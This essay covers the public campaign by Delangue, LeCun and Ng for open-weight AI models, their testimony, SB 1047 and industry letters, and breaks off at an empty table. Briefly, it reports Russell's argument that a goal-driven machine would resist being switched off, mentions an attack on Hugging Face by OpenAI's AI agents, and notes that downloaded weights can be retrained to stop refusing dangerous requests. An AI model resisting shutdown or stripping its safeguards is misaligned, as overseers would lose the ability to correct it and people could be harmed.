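# Clément Delangue, Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and the campaign for open AI models

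## The people, their organisations and the dispute over open models

Clément Delangue, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng are among the best-known public defenders of openly released AI models. Delangue is co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets made by others. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook, for years and now chairs a research start-up. Ng teaches machine learning to a very large online audience and invests in new AI companies. Since 2023 all three have argued against laws that would restrict powerful models because of fears of catastrophe. Commentators often group them, together with Meta, as an "open-source camp". The phrase describes a shared position, and no formal agreement between the three men is publicly known.

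### What it means to release a model

They mainly defend the freedom to publish a model's weights. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very long calculation that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in that calculation. They start out random, and training gradually adjusts them using an enormous quantity of text until the predictions become good. Almost everything the trained model can do is in those numbers. The program that runs the calculation is comparatively short, and versions of it are freely available, so the dispute is much more about weights than code. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs about as much as copying any other large file.

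Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model that uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters at any one step. Two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the whole model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through the developer's own service. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT as examples of closed models. The operator of a closed service keeps control after release and can log and filter requests, ban a customer, or change the model overnight. Somebody who has downloaded the weights can run the model offline on confidential records, keep a version that works,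 study its internals, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a modest set of examples to change its behaviour.

There are also options between fully open and fully closed release. Delangue told TIME, for its 2023 list of influential people in AI, that developers on Hugging Face could share a model with only a chosen group, for example to support research.

People in this debate use "open source" loosely, but it has a stricter meaning than "open weight". In software, it means that anyone may study, change and share the code for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition, extended it to AI in October 2024. To meet the AI definition, developers must supply the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most open-weight models don't meet that standard,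 and some also restrict how people may use them. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, found that under the licence for Muse Spark Open, companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta before they deploy the model in products. Users must also display the words "Built with Muse" and accept a policy on permitted uses, and the same terms apply to the model's outputs. Lambert concluded that the use policy alone disqualifies the model by the standards of open-source software.

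The open-source label can matter in law. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some of its duties, but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not apply to models that regulators class as carrying systemic risk. A developer of a very powerful model therefore gains little legal relief from opening it.

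### Who the defenders are, and what they stand to gain

Hugging Face began in 2016 as a chatbot company and became the place where AI developers publish their work. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counted more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets on the platform, with more than 18 million individual users and 200,000 companies. Fortune (2026) put its revenue at roughly $150 million a year. Delangue has a direct commercial interest in openness, because the platform grows with the number of models that people are free to share. Nvidia, the chipmaker that agreed in September 2026 to buy the company, named possible government restrictions on open-source AI, and on models from China, as risks to the business, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*.

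None of this makes Delangue's stated reasons insincere. In the TIME interview, he said the biggest risk was power and understanding being "concentrated in the hands of a few", and argued that regulators cannot regulate systems without seeing into them. In this debate, concentration of power means that a few companies or states control AI capability and the wealth it brings. The year before the sale, Hugging Face refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly because it did not want one dominant investor, according to Fortune. Refusing meant giving up that money, and it fits Delangue's stated concern better than the later sale does.

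LeCun is a researcher who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's models. He was already at Meta by then, and spent twelve years there building up its AI research. He left in November 2025, convinced that large language models are a dead end, according to The Next Web (2026). His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI), is working on "world models", which Fortune (2025) described as systems that understand physics, keep a persistent memory and plan complex actions. LeCun is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun runs the company.

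LeCun's interest in openness at Meta came from heading a laboratory whose researchers built their standing on published work. He now favours openness because AMI is a newcomer that needs outside researchers to take up its unfashionable approach. Metavert quotes LeBrun's view that "things move faster when they're open" and that a research community around AMI serves the company's interest. The commitment Metavert reports covers research papers and code, which is narrower than a promise to publish the weights of every model. LeCun also has a political reason for supporting open models. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports a June 2026 keynote at the United Nations in which LeCun argued that most countries cannot afford to build their own language models and, without open models, would depend on a few American and Chinese companies.

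Ng's work is spread across more organisations. He was the founding lead of the Google Brain research team and later chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, and he co-founded Coursera, which sells online courses. More than 8 million people have taken an AI class from him, according to NACD's *Dr. Andrew Ng*, a profile from an American association of company directors. His present ventures include DeepLearning.AI, which trains people to build with AI, and AI Fund, a "venture studio" that helps entrepreneurs start companies, according to NACD's *Andrew Ng*. Both give him an interest in open models, because his students and start-ups build on models that others have paid to train and can build more when those models are cheaper and less restricted.

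Ng also sits on the board of Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, a company that keeps its models closed. Amazon's cloud service is also one of the places where developers can download Muse Spark Open. Unlike Delangue's, Ng's commercial ties do not all favour open weights.

Meta's Llama models gave the group something to defend. They began to appear in early 2023 and were for a time the most capable models that outsiders could download, and thousands of developers built on them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2024 that the company did not make its money by selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away. He also said that a widely used free model would keep Meta from depending on a rival's closed one.

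That reasoning has since weakened. VentureBeat traced the change to the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025, after which Zuckerberg rebuilt Meta's AI work around a new division under Alexandr Wang. The division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, it was also Meta's first without open weights. Even Ng's company, in *Life After Llama*, called this a pivot away from the open-weights strategy.

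Meta has released weights again since then, though not those of its best models. In August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single consumer graphics card, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). On 12 October it introduced its most capable models to date, the Muse Wonder family, and offered them only through its own paid and developer services (Meta, 2026, *Muse Wonder*). Three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Lambert judged this model most likely a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and Meta was by then already running the stronger Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Muse Spark Open was the strongest American open-weight model by some margin, but it was still behind the best Chinese ones. Wang told Fried (2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete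 with OpenAI, Anthropic*), "We're still committed to open source", but Meta would not say whether it would ever open the Wonder family. As of October 2026, Meta publishes good models but sells access to its leading ones, a different policy from the one LeCun defended throughout 2023.

### How the dispute arose in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked every AI laboratory in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Bengio, Elon Musk and eventually tens of thousands of others signed the letter, but no major laboratory announced a pause.

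On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It proposed no measures, which helped it attract prominent signatories. They included Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but LeCun did not sign.

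Neither text proposed a ban on publishing weights. The conflict with open models came from a third idea, that governments should license the development of powerful AI. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license work above some threshold of capability and be able to revoke the licence. He added that the rules should not slow down small companies or open-source projects. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework in which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models.

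A licence of this kind is hard to reconcile with open release, whatever the intent behind it, because revoking it can stop a company from offering a service but doesn't affect copies already on other people's computers. Blumenthal and Hawley had in mind the recent leak of Meta's first Llama model. In February 2023 Meta had given the model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. The two senators wrote to Zuckerberg in June to ask how that had happened. The following month Meta released Llama 2 to the public, for commercial use as well as research.

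The central worry about such releases is that the developer cannot recall the weights once copies have spread, even if someone later finds that the model gives real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, or run it without the filters that a closed service uses.

Meta now accepts part of this. It gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights would be public, and in the model's documentation, which Lambert quotes, it recommends that anyone deploying the model add further guardrails. The training may deter casual misuse, but someone determined to undo it can use the same methods that developers use to customise the model for legitimate purposes. Anyone deploying the model can also ignore the recommendation.

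Defenders of open models were suspicious of the list of signatories. Several of the people who warned of extinction ran the companies best placed to obtain a licence, while a start-up or a university would find the same rules far harder to meet. Economists use the term regulatory capture for rules shaped to serve the established firms they are meant to restrain. Ng told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the extinction warnings were science fiction. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he held the same opinion three years later and also called the warnings a publicity wave meant to influence regulation. Delangue, who testified to Congress in June 2023, argued on POLITICO Tech's *The Hugging Face case for open AI* that open models are safe and act as a check on the market power of large technology companies. Advocates of open models usually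 propose placing legal duties on products and applications, such as a medical device or a hiring tool, instead of regulating the development and release of models.

### What would count as an alliance

Similar arguments are the easiest evidence of a connection to find, but they are weak evidence on their own. A platform owner, a laboratory head and a teacher who invests in start-ups could each come to support open models without speaking to the others, because each benefits from them in a different way. Agreement on details is stronger evidence than agreement on the conclusion. Two people who reject licensing for the same reason, and would accept the same rules in its place, are closer than two who merely dislike the same bill.

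Joint acts, such as a letter that two of them signed, a body that their organisations founded together or an event they held together, are better evidence. A document signed by Meta does not commit LeCun personally, and one signed by Hugging Face records the company's position, even when Delangue, its chief executive, shares it.

The hardest test of whether Delangue, LeCun and Ng are allies comes from events that make it harder for them to agree. For example, a bill may exempt small developers but not Meta, a Chinese company may release a better open model than any American one, or Meta may keep its best work closed. The three can fairly be called an alliance if they take the same position in such cases, even when it hurts one of their own organisations. If their positions instead follow their separate interests, they shared little more than a common opponent in 2023.

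## What Delangue, LeCun and Ng argued in testimony and writing

Delangue, LeCun and Ng each set out their case in 2023. Delangue testified to the House Science Committee on 22 June, LeCun testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September, and Ng published an open letter in his newsletter in mid-November. Delangue spoke for his own company. LeCun appeared as Meta's chief AI scientist and often wrote "we", so his testimony reflects Meta's position as much as his own. Ng was the bluntest of the three, perhaps because he didn't have to persuade a committee.

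Four arguments recur in the debate, but none of the three men made all of them in these texts.

| Argument | Delangue, June | LeCun, September | Ng, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models are safer because more people can inspect them | Central | Central | Absent |
| Concentration of power is the greater danger | Strong, though he does not rank the dangers | Brief | Mainly a worry about countries falling behind |
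| Law should regulate uses, not models | Made in answer to a question | Absent | Central |
| Fear of catastrophe serves established firms | Absent | Absent | Explicit |

### Safety through inspection

Delangue (2023), in *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, argued that access to models and training data lets outsiders audit a system and reduce its risks. His best example was a watermark for machine-written text, which researchers at the University of Maryland tested on OPT, an open language model from Meta. Each time the model picks a word, the method makes it favour a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary, and a detector later counts how many words come from that part. Testing the method requires changing how the model picks words, which is much easier with access to the weights than through a closed service.

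He also cited a Stanford University study that scored AI developers against the draft of the EU's AI Act. BigScience, a research project that Hugging Face helped run, was the only one to score above 75%, and several companies, including Anthropic, scored below 25%. This is weaker evidence, because a high score did not mean that a model was less likely to cause harm. Many of the draft's requirements concerned disclosure, which an open project does by design.

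Delangue conceded that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors". Hugging Face's answer, which he called "ethical openness", was to document each model, restrict who may download sensitive ones, and moderate the platform. Restricting downloads helps only until someone who has the file passes it on. Hugging Face's *Written evidence (LLM0019)*, submitted to the UK Parliament, described release as a spectrum from fully closed to fully open, with trade-offs at every point.

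LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, made a similar case by analogy with software. The internet runs on open programs such as Linux, and he expected an open community to find and fix flaws in AI models too. But he added that not every model "can or should be open sourced". He also stressed how limited models were at the time. No domestic robot could clear the table and fill the dishwasher, which a child easily learns to do.

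Both of LeCun's supporting arguments have weaknesses. A programmer can read open-source code, find the faulty line and publish a correction, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Even if a corrected model is released, an attacker can keep the old copy. As for the limits of the technology, models are much more capable now than in 2023. LeCun still thinks large language models are a dead end, and he may be right that they won't lead to human-like intelligence, but a model doesn't need human-like intelligence to help a criminal.

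In July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee the main objection to open models, which is that the developer loses control of them. After an uncontrolled release, he said, "it's entirely out of your hands", according to the transcript in *Senate Hearing 118-108*. He saw room for small and medium-sized open models, and called the risks of those already released "relatively limited". He was worried about how models might help with biological attacks in two or three years.

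Three years later, on 27 July 2026, Amodei restated the position for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He still held that developers cannot withdraw released weights and can hardly monitor their use. He proposed mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He wrote that these tests should determine whether open models add to the risk.

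Amodei was answering an industry letter published that month in support of open weights. The letter, as quoted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), repeats the inspection argument almost exactly as Delangue and LeCun had made it. He thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders. In biology, a capable model might help somebody make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

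Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest because it sells access to closed models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported accusations, which Amodei rejected, that it was shielding that business from competition. Equal testing might also affect open developers more, since a closed service could perhaps pass by filtering dangerous requests, whereas anyone who downloads a model can remove its filters. This disadvantage follows from the same difference in control that worries Amodei.

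By 2026 Delangue was also arguing about who can use a capable model in an emergency. Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026) reports that he told the UN Security Council how closed models had failed to help defend Hugging Face when OpenAI's AI agents attacked it. He said the danger was asymmetry. This argument is stronger than the general claim about inspection because it rests on a specific incident, but it may not apply to biology, where defence is much slower.

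Inspection has real benefits, but it does not answer the objection that release is irreversible. Delangue faced that objection in 2023, when Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, proposed that experts try to make the largest models misbehave before anyone released them openly, because "we're unable to take it back". In the transcript, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Delangue replied that secrecy slows the United States more than China. That may be true, but it is an argument about competition and does not address Matheny's point.

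### Concentration of power

Delangue told the House committee that openness would help universities, civil society and policymakers "counterbalance the power of big private companies". He also mentioned small businesses, such as a marble cutter using AI to identify material and a print shop using it to design T-shirts. He expected most companies to prefer small, specialised models, and gave the example of a bank's chatbot, which does not need to explain the meaning of life.

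This assumes that access to finished models spreads power widely, but being able to use a model doesn't necessarily enable people to make the next one. Shahin Farshchi, an investor in Hugging Face, told the same hearing that start-ups depended on Google, Amazon and Microsoft for the computing power to train models. Delangue recognised the problem and supported a public computing resource for researchers. Without one, the supply of strong open models depends on rich companies continuing to give them away, and Meta has since become more selective about doing so.

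LeCun warned in one sentence that AI should not be developed "behind closed doors by a handful of companies". He then made a proposal in some tension with that warning. He wanted a shared open model to become the industry standard, instead of dozens of companies each building their own. The company that trained the shared model would have less control than the owner of a closed one, because others could modify it, but it would still have shaped everything built on top. In 2023 that company was most likely to be Meta. LeCun also told the senators that openness would keep American companies ahead of the country's adversaries. By 2026, at the United Nations, he was warning against dependence on American companies too.

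Ng wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) that much of the talent and technology for generative AI was in the United States, and that barriers to open source would make it harder for other countries to catch up. His underlying premise was that more intelligence, human or artificial, makes the world better off. Someone who doubts that premise has little reason to accept his conclusion, because wider access would then spread harm along with benefit.

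None of the three texts explicitly compares the risk of concentrated power with the risk of catastrophe. Delangue came closest in the TIME interview that year, when he called concentration the biggest risk. In November 2026, he put the risk of extinction near zero and said the real danger came from building AI behind closed doors, according to Sina's *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车* (2026).

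People on the other side fear concentrated power too. At the July 2023 hearing Yoshua Bengio warned that a democratic country with sole control of a superhuman AI might not stay democratic. He wanted non-profit laboratories in several allied countries, which would keep some of their research secret. Amodei's chief worry in 2026 was that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful AI, and he thought that whether they published the weights made no difference to that danger. The two sides disagree about the remedy. Publishing weights gives a capability to everybody, while Bengio would share it only among governments and institutions that can check one another.

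### Regulating uses instead of models

Ng's letter centred on the distinction between technology and its applications. He approved of the parts of the EU's AI Act that dealt with sorting job applicants or predicting crime, but objected to its "onerous reporting requirements" for companies that develop the underlying models. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that it would be strange to hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb.

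Delangue said something close to this when the committee's chairman asked how Congress could avoid stifling innovation. He answered that AI was like software and that the important thing was to regulate "the final use cases". But his written testimony also called for detailed documentation and better risk evaluation for all AI systems, including models and datasets, however open they were. Ng objected to heavy reporting duties on model developers, while Delangue was proud of how well BigScience would have met them. The difference fits their positions, since Hugging Face already hosted more than 250,000 "model cards", short documents describing what a model does and where it fails.

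In his testimony, LeCun welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Those are largely rules about models, and he did not make Ng's argument for separating technology from its applications. Elsewhere he was much closer to Ng. He told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive, and Ng wrote in his letter that LeCun draws the same distinction.

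Matheny answered at the House hearing that with the largest models "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases". Rules on uses can also be hard to enforce. They work well for a hospital or an employer, which can be easily found and has a reputation to protect, but they do little to stop a criminal who has downloaded a model, beyond outlawing the eventual crime, which is usually illegal already. According to Bolt (2026), in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face's CEO Says We Doesn't Need*, Delangue still thought after the attack on Hugging Face that current cybercrime laws were likely to be sufficient for AI.

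Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the senators a different comparison from Ng's motor. He said that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer built a bomb, nobody would excuse the company because the packet carried a warning. Which comparison fits better depends on how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already do. The motor is the better comparison for most models, but finding out whether it fits the most capable ones requires testing, which is of little use after release.

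### The charge that fear serves established firms

Ng wrote that some companies "that would rather not compete with open-source", along with some non-profits and individuals, were exaggerating the risks of AI, which gave legislators cover to pass rules that would hamper open source. He also described American officials who wanted to keep open technology from the country's adversaries, a motive he took seriously but disagreed with.

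LeCun praised the voluntary safety commitments that Meta and its rivals had made at the White House when he testified to the Senate, but in October he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture. He made the accusation on X in a reply to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who had listed Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the people whose warnings he thought deserved a proper answer. LeCun told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to those who wanted to ban open AI research.

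The quarrel rested on a scientific disagreement. Russell had argued for years that a machine pursuing almost any fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Hinton and Bengio had developed similar fears about systems that might soon be more capable than people. LeCun answered that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers could build future systems with safe objectives and firm limits. He also thought such systems would need a different design from today's language models.

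Hinton answered Ng's charge of capture by saying that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. LeCun then said that Hinton and Bengio were helping the companies inadvertently. His claim is more careful than Ng's because it does not require the people who raise the alarm to be insincere, but it has no bearing on whether they are wrong.

The remedies that independent academics proposed are further evidence against a simple story of regulatory capture. Bengio told the senators that the laboratories working on defences against dangerous AI should not be run for profit. Russell wanted regulators to remove an unsafe system from the market until its maker could show that the failure would not recur, even if the company went out of business. An established AI company would not design either plan to serve its own interests. The senators were also aware of the risk of capture.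 Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that agencies often "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate", and suggested letting citizens sue as a check.

A weaker version of the charge is sound, namely that costly rules favour large companies, whatever the rules' supporters intend. Delangue never questions anyone's motives in his testimony, and what he says is compatible with this version.

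### A test case: California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, made the debate more specific. The final bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and cost more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned at a cost of more than $10 million. According to Fortune (2024), Wiener stressed that most smaller start-ups would be exempt.

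Developers of covered models would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. They would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut a model down. Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists further duties: a yearly outside audit, reports of safety incidents, and steps to make the actions of a model and its derivatives traceable to that model. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, and it proposed a public computing cluster. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

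The difficulty for open developers was that they would still have been responsible for a modified version of their model if somebody spent less than $10 million on changing it. Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, which removed an impossible demand, but a developer could still have faced a lawsuit over what someone else did with the weights. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener in a joint letter that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. In a letter published by R Street, a coalition accepted that the bill banned no existing open model, but predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out.

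Supporters of the bill thought this was much of its purpose, since somebody who spends $100 million on a model can afford to check whether it is dangerous before giving it away. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that the companies "just don't want to face that accountability" (*The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world*, 2024). Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the bill.

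Hugging Face took a more moderate position than its place in the "open-source camp" would suggest. The joint letter of 8 August supported the aim of responsible development, praised the public computing cluster and asked for changes. It objected, among other things, to a vague duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety and to the wide powers of a new state agency division. Amendments later that month replaced the wording and dropped the division but kept the responsibility for derivatives. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, had already told Fortune (2024) that the intent of making developers more accountable was "definitely in line" with the company's earlier positions.

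These are statements by the company and one of its staff. No public statement on SB 1047 by Delangue himself is easy to find, although he may have commented on social media. LeCun opposed the bill as a regulation of research and development, and Ng campaigned against it in several letters. After the veto, Ng's *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) began "We won!" and thanked Delangue and LeCun among those instrumental in defeating the bill. Ng credited Delangue with having "championed openness", which is less specific than his thanks to others for organising opponents or analysing the bill's text. The credit shows that Ng considered Delangue an ally, but it does not establish what Delangue thought of the bill.

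SB 1047 also fits the charge of regulatory capture badly, because most of the leading firms opposed it. Local News Matters (2024) reported that Meta and Google both wrote to lawmakers against the bill, and OpenAI also criticized it. Anthropic became more supportive after Wiener adopted several of its amendments, so one established company did help to shape the text.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He cited the burden on companies and California's lead in the industry, and warned of "a false sense of security", according to The Verge's *California ai regulation news stories*. In an argument similar to Ng's, he said the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He also objected that the smaller models it did not cover might be just as dangerous, an objection that does not support lighter regulation. Ng quoted Newsom's call for evidence-based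 rules but left out the governor's agreement with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It drops SB 1047's annual audits, shutdown requirement and responsibility for preventing critical harms. The head of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment group, praised SB 53 in a California State Senate press release for giving companies clarity, which Hugging Face had found lacking in SB 1047. SB 53 still breaks Ng's rule because it regulates the developers of models and not their applications, but a company can comply with it and publish its weights.

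## What they signed, joined and did together

LeCun and Ng acted together in public at least twice in 2023. In April they held an online conversation to argue against the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for, and in the autumn both signed a statement in favour of openness. It is harder to find occasions when Delangue acted with either of them. His company and Meta are both named on several documents, but LeCun and Ng are mostly absent from the letters he is known to have signed himself.

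### Statements and memberships in 2023

In July 2023 Meta (2023) published a three-sentence statement supporting its open release of Llama, with about a hundred signatories. Julien Chaumond, a co-founder of Hugging Face and its chief technology officer, signed it. Delangue, Ng and LeCun did not, although LeCun worked for Meta. The statement covers only "today's Llama models", so the signatories made no commitment about stronger ones. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, also signed it, and he now runs the Meta division that keeps its best models closed.

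Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* came out at the end of October 2023, just before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The signatories include Ng, listed with AI Fund; LeCun, listed with Meta; Chaumond; and Yacine Jernite, the Hugging Face researcher who later commented on SB 1047. Delangue is not among the 82 signatories Mozilla displays under the text, but he may be among the rest of the 1,821.

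The statement acknowledges that malicious people can abuse open models, but says that they can abuse closed ones too and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It also warns that rushing into the wrong regulation can concentrate power. LeCun and Ng were making similar arguments at the time. But the statement also proposes to help regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems, which is harder to reconcile with the letter Ng published two weeks later against burdening model developers.

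The text had to be general, because the people who signed it disagreed about much else. Amba Kak signed for the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of large technology companies. So did Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that has lobbied against strict AI laws. The signatories acknowledged "different, and sometimes divergent, perspectives", including on how developers should release open models. The signatures of LeCun, Ng and Kak show only that all three rejected tight control of models as the only route to safety.

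A signature is good evidence of which side someone wanted to be on, but much weaker evidence that they believed every sentence, because signatories don't necessarily check what they sign. In November 2023 LeCun signed a letter to President Biden, organised by Andreessen Horowitz, warning that new federal rules could restrict open-source AI. The letter falsely claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, meaning that people can't see how a model reaches its conclusions. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who also signed, later admitted that the claim was false and said he hadn't proofread the letter.

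In December 2023, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 organisations as founding members and collaborators. Hugging Face was among them, while AI Fund and DeepLearning.AI were not. LeCun had ties to two of the organisations, Meta and New York University, where he is a professor, but Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, spoke for Meta in the announcement.

The alliance planned to develop safety benchmarks, support open models and inform public debate about "precision regulation", IBM's term for rules aimed at particular uses of AI. The announcement did not oblige members to publish their own models, and Clegg said the shared work would help "whether models are shared openly or not". The alliance also aimed to encourage a wider range of AI chips. Its founding members included AMD, Intel and Cerebras, which all compete with Nvidia, but not Nvidia itself.

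### Delangue's letters in 2025

In February 2025, Delangue signed an open letter calling for "public goods" in AI. Kahn (2025) named six of the ten initial signatories in *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter*. They were Delangue, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, Fidji Simo of the delivery company Instacart, the investor Brent Hoberman, and Ren Ito of the Japanese company Sakana AI. LeCun and Ng are not among those six. The letter circulated just before the AI Action Summit in Paris. Earlier summits had focused on catastrophic risks, but the French government wanted to give more attention to AI's benefits and to harms such as job losses and discrimination.

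The letter asks governments, companies and civil society to help create datasets that researchers can use without compromising privacy, for example to study cancer. It also asks for incentives to develop smaller open models that use less energy, and for research into how AI affects schools, hospitals and care at home. These requests match Delangue's 2023 testimony, in which he expected most companies to prefer small models and supported public computing for researchers. None of them is an argument against regulation. Because the requests are specific and there were few initial signatories, his signature here reveals more about his views than a name among 1,821 would.

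In August 2025 he also backed The ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models. It warned that the United States was losing its lead in open models to China, and recommended that several American laboratories train such models, using clusters of at least 10,000 leading AI chips. It argued that splitting the money among many small projects would not produce leading models. The February letter had asked for smaller models and did not, in Kahn's account, appeal to national rivalry. The two texts are compatible, since the project calls for models of every size, but under their proposals public money would be spent quite differently. LeCun and Ng are not among the project's 15 notable signatories.

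The project's figures also illustrate the commercial tie between Hugging Face and Meta. Meta distributed its Llama models through Hugging Face's platform, where the Llama 3 family passed 120 million downloads. In autumn 2024, nearly half of the new modified models were based on Llama. By August 2025 its share had fallen to 15%, while Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for more than 40%. Hugging Face probably lost little, because it hosts both and, although it has a commercial reason to welcome Meta's releases, it has none to prefer Meta to a Chinese competitor.

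### The open-weights letter of July 2026

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) drew support from far more of the industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a co-author of the letter, shared it on 24 July 2026. The first 25 signatories included Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Mozilla. The American government was then considering whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. According to Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026), the debate followed the Chinese company Moonshot AI's release on 16 July of Kimi K3, which ranked among the most capable models in the world. The letter presents open models as a foundation of American leadership and does not mention China.

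The letter asks policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also defends distillation, the use of one model's outputs to help train another. White House adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of copying an American model this way. The letter calls distillation a normal technique and says that specific laws and contracts should deal with unlawful uses.

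The letter concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". It argues that defenders still need models of comparable strength because attackers already use advanced AI. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This standard could work for fraud, where the first cases do limited damage and regulators can learn from them. It works badly for a pandemic virus, since the first demonstrated harm could be catastrophic.

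By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed the letter, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which has the same text and the longer list of signatories. LeCun's company AMI Labs is not on the list, and neither are Ng's AI Fund and DeepLearning.AI. Their absence is not evidence of disagreement, since companies have many ordinary reasons not to sign a letter, and LeCun had argued for open models at the United Nations only a month earlier. Meta signed, but LeCun had left by then, so its signature is not evidence of his view. Amazon also signed, and Ng sits on its board, but that does not commit him personally. There is better evidence about Delangue, who publicly praised the letter in September as a sign of how closely Nvidia's mission matched his own.

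OpenAI and Google also joined, although both keep their leading models closed. Anthropic did not sign. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggested that everyone speaking out against a ban had a business reason to do so. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Replit, a programming service, builds on other companies' models and would like them to be cheaper. OpenAI may not want the government to decide which models companies can offer. These companies can support the letter without sharing Delangue's worry about concentrated power.

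The table separates what the three men signed from what their organisations did.

| Document | Delangue | LeCun | Ng | Their organisations |
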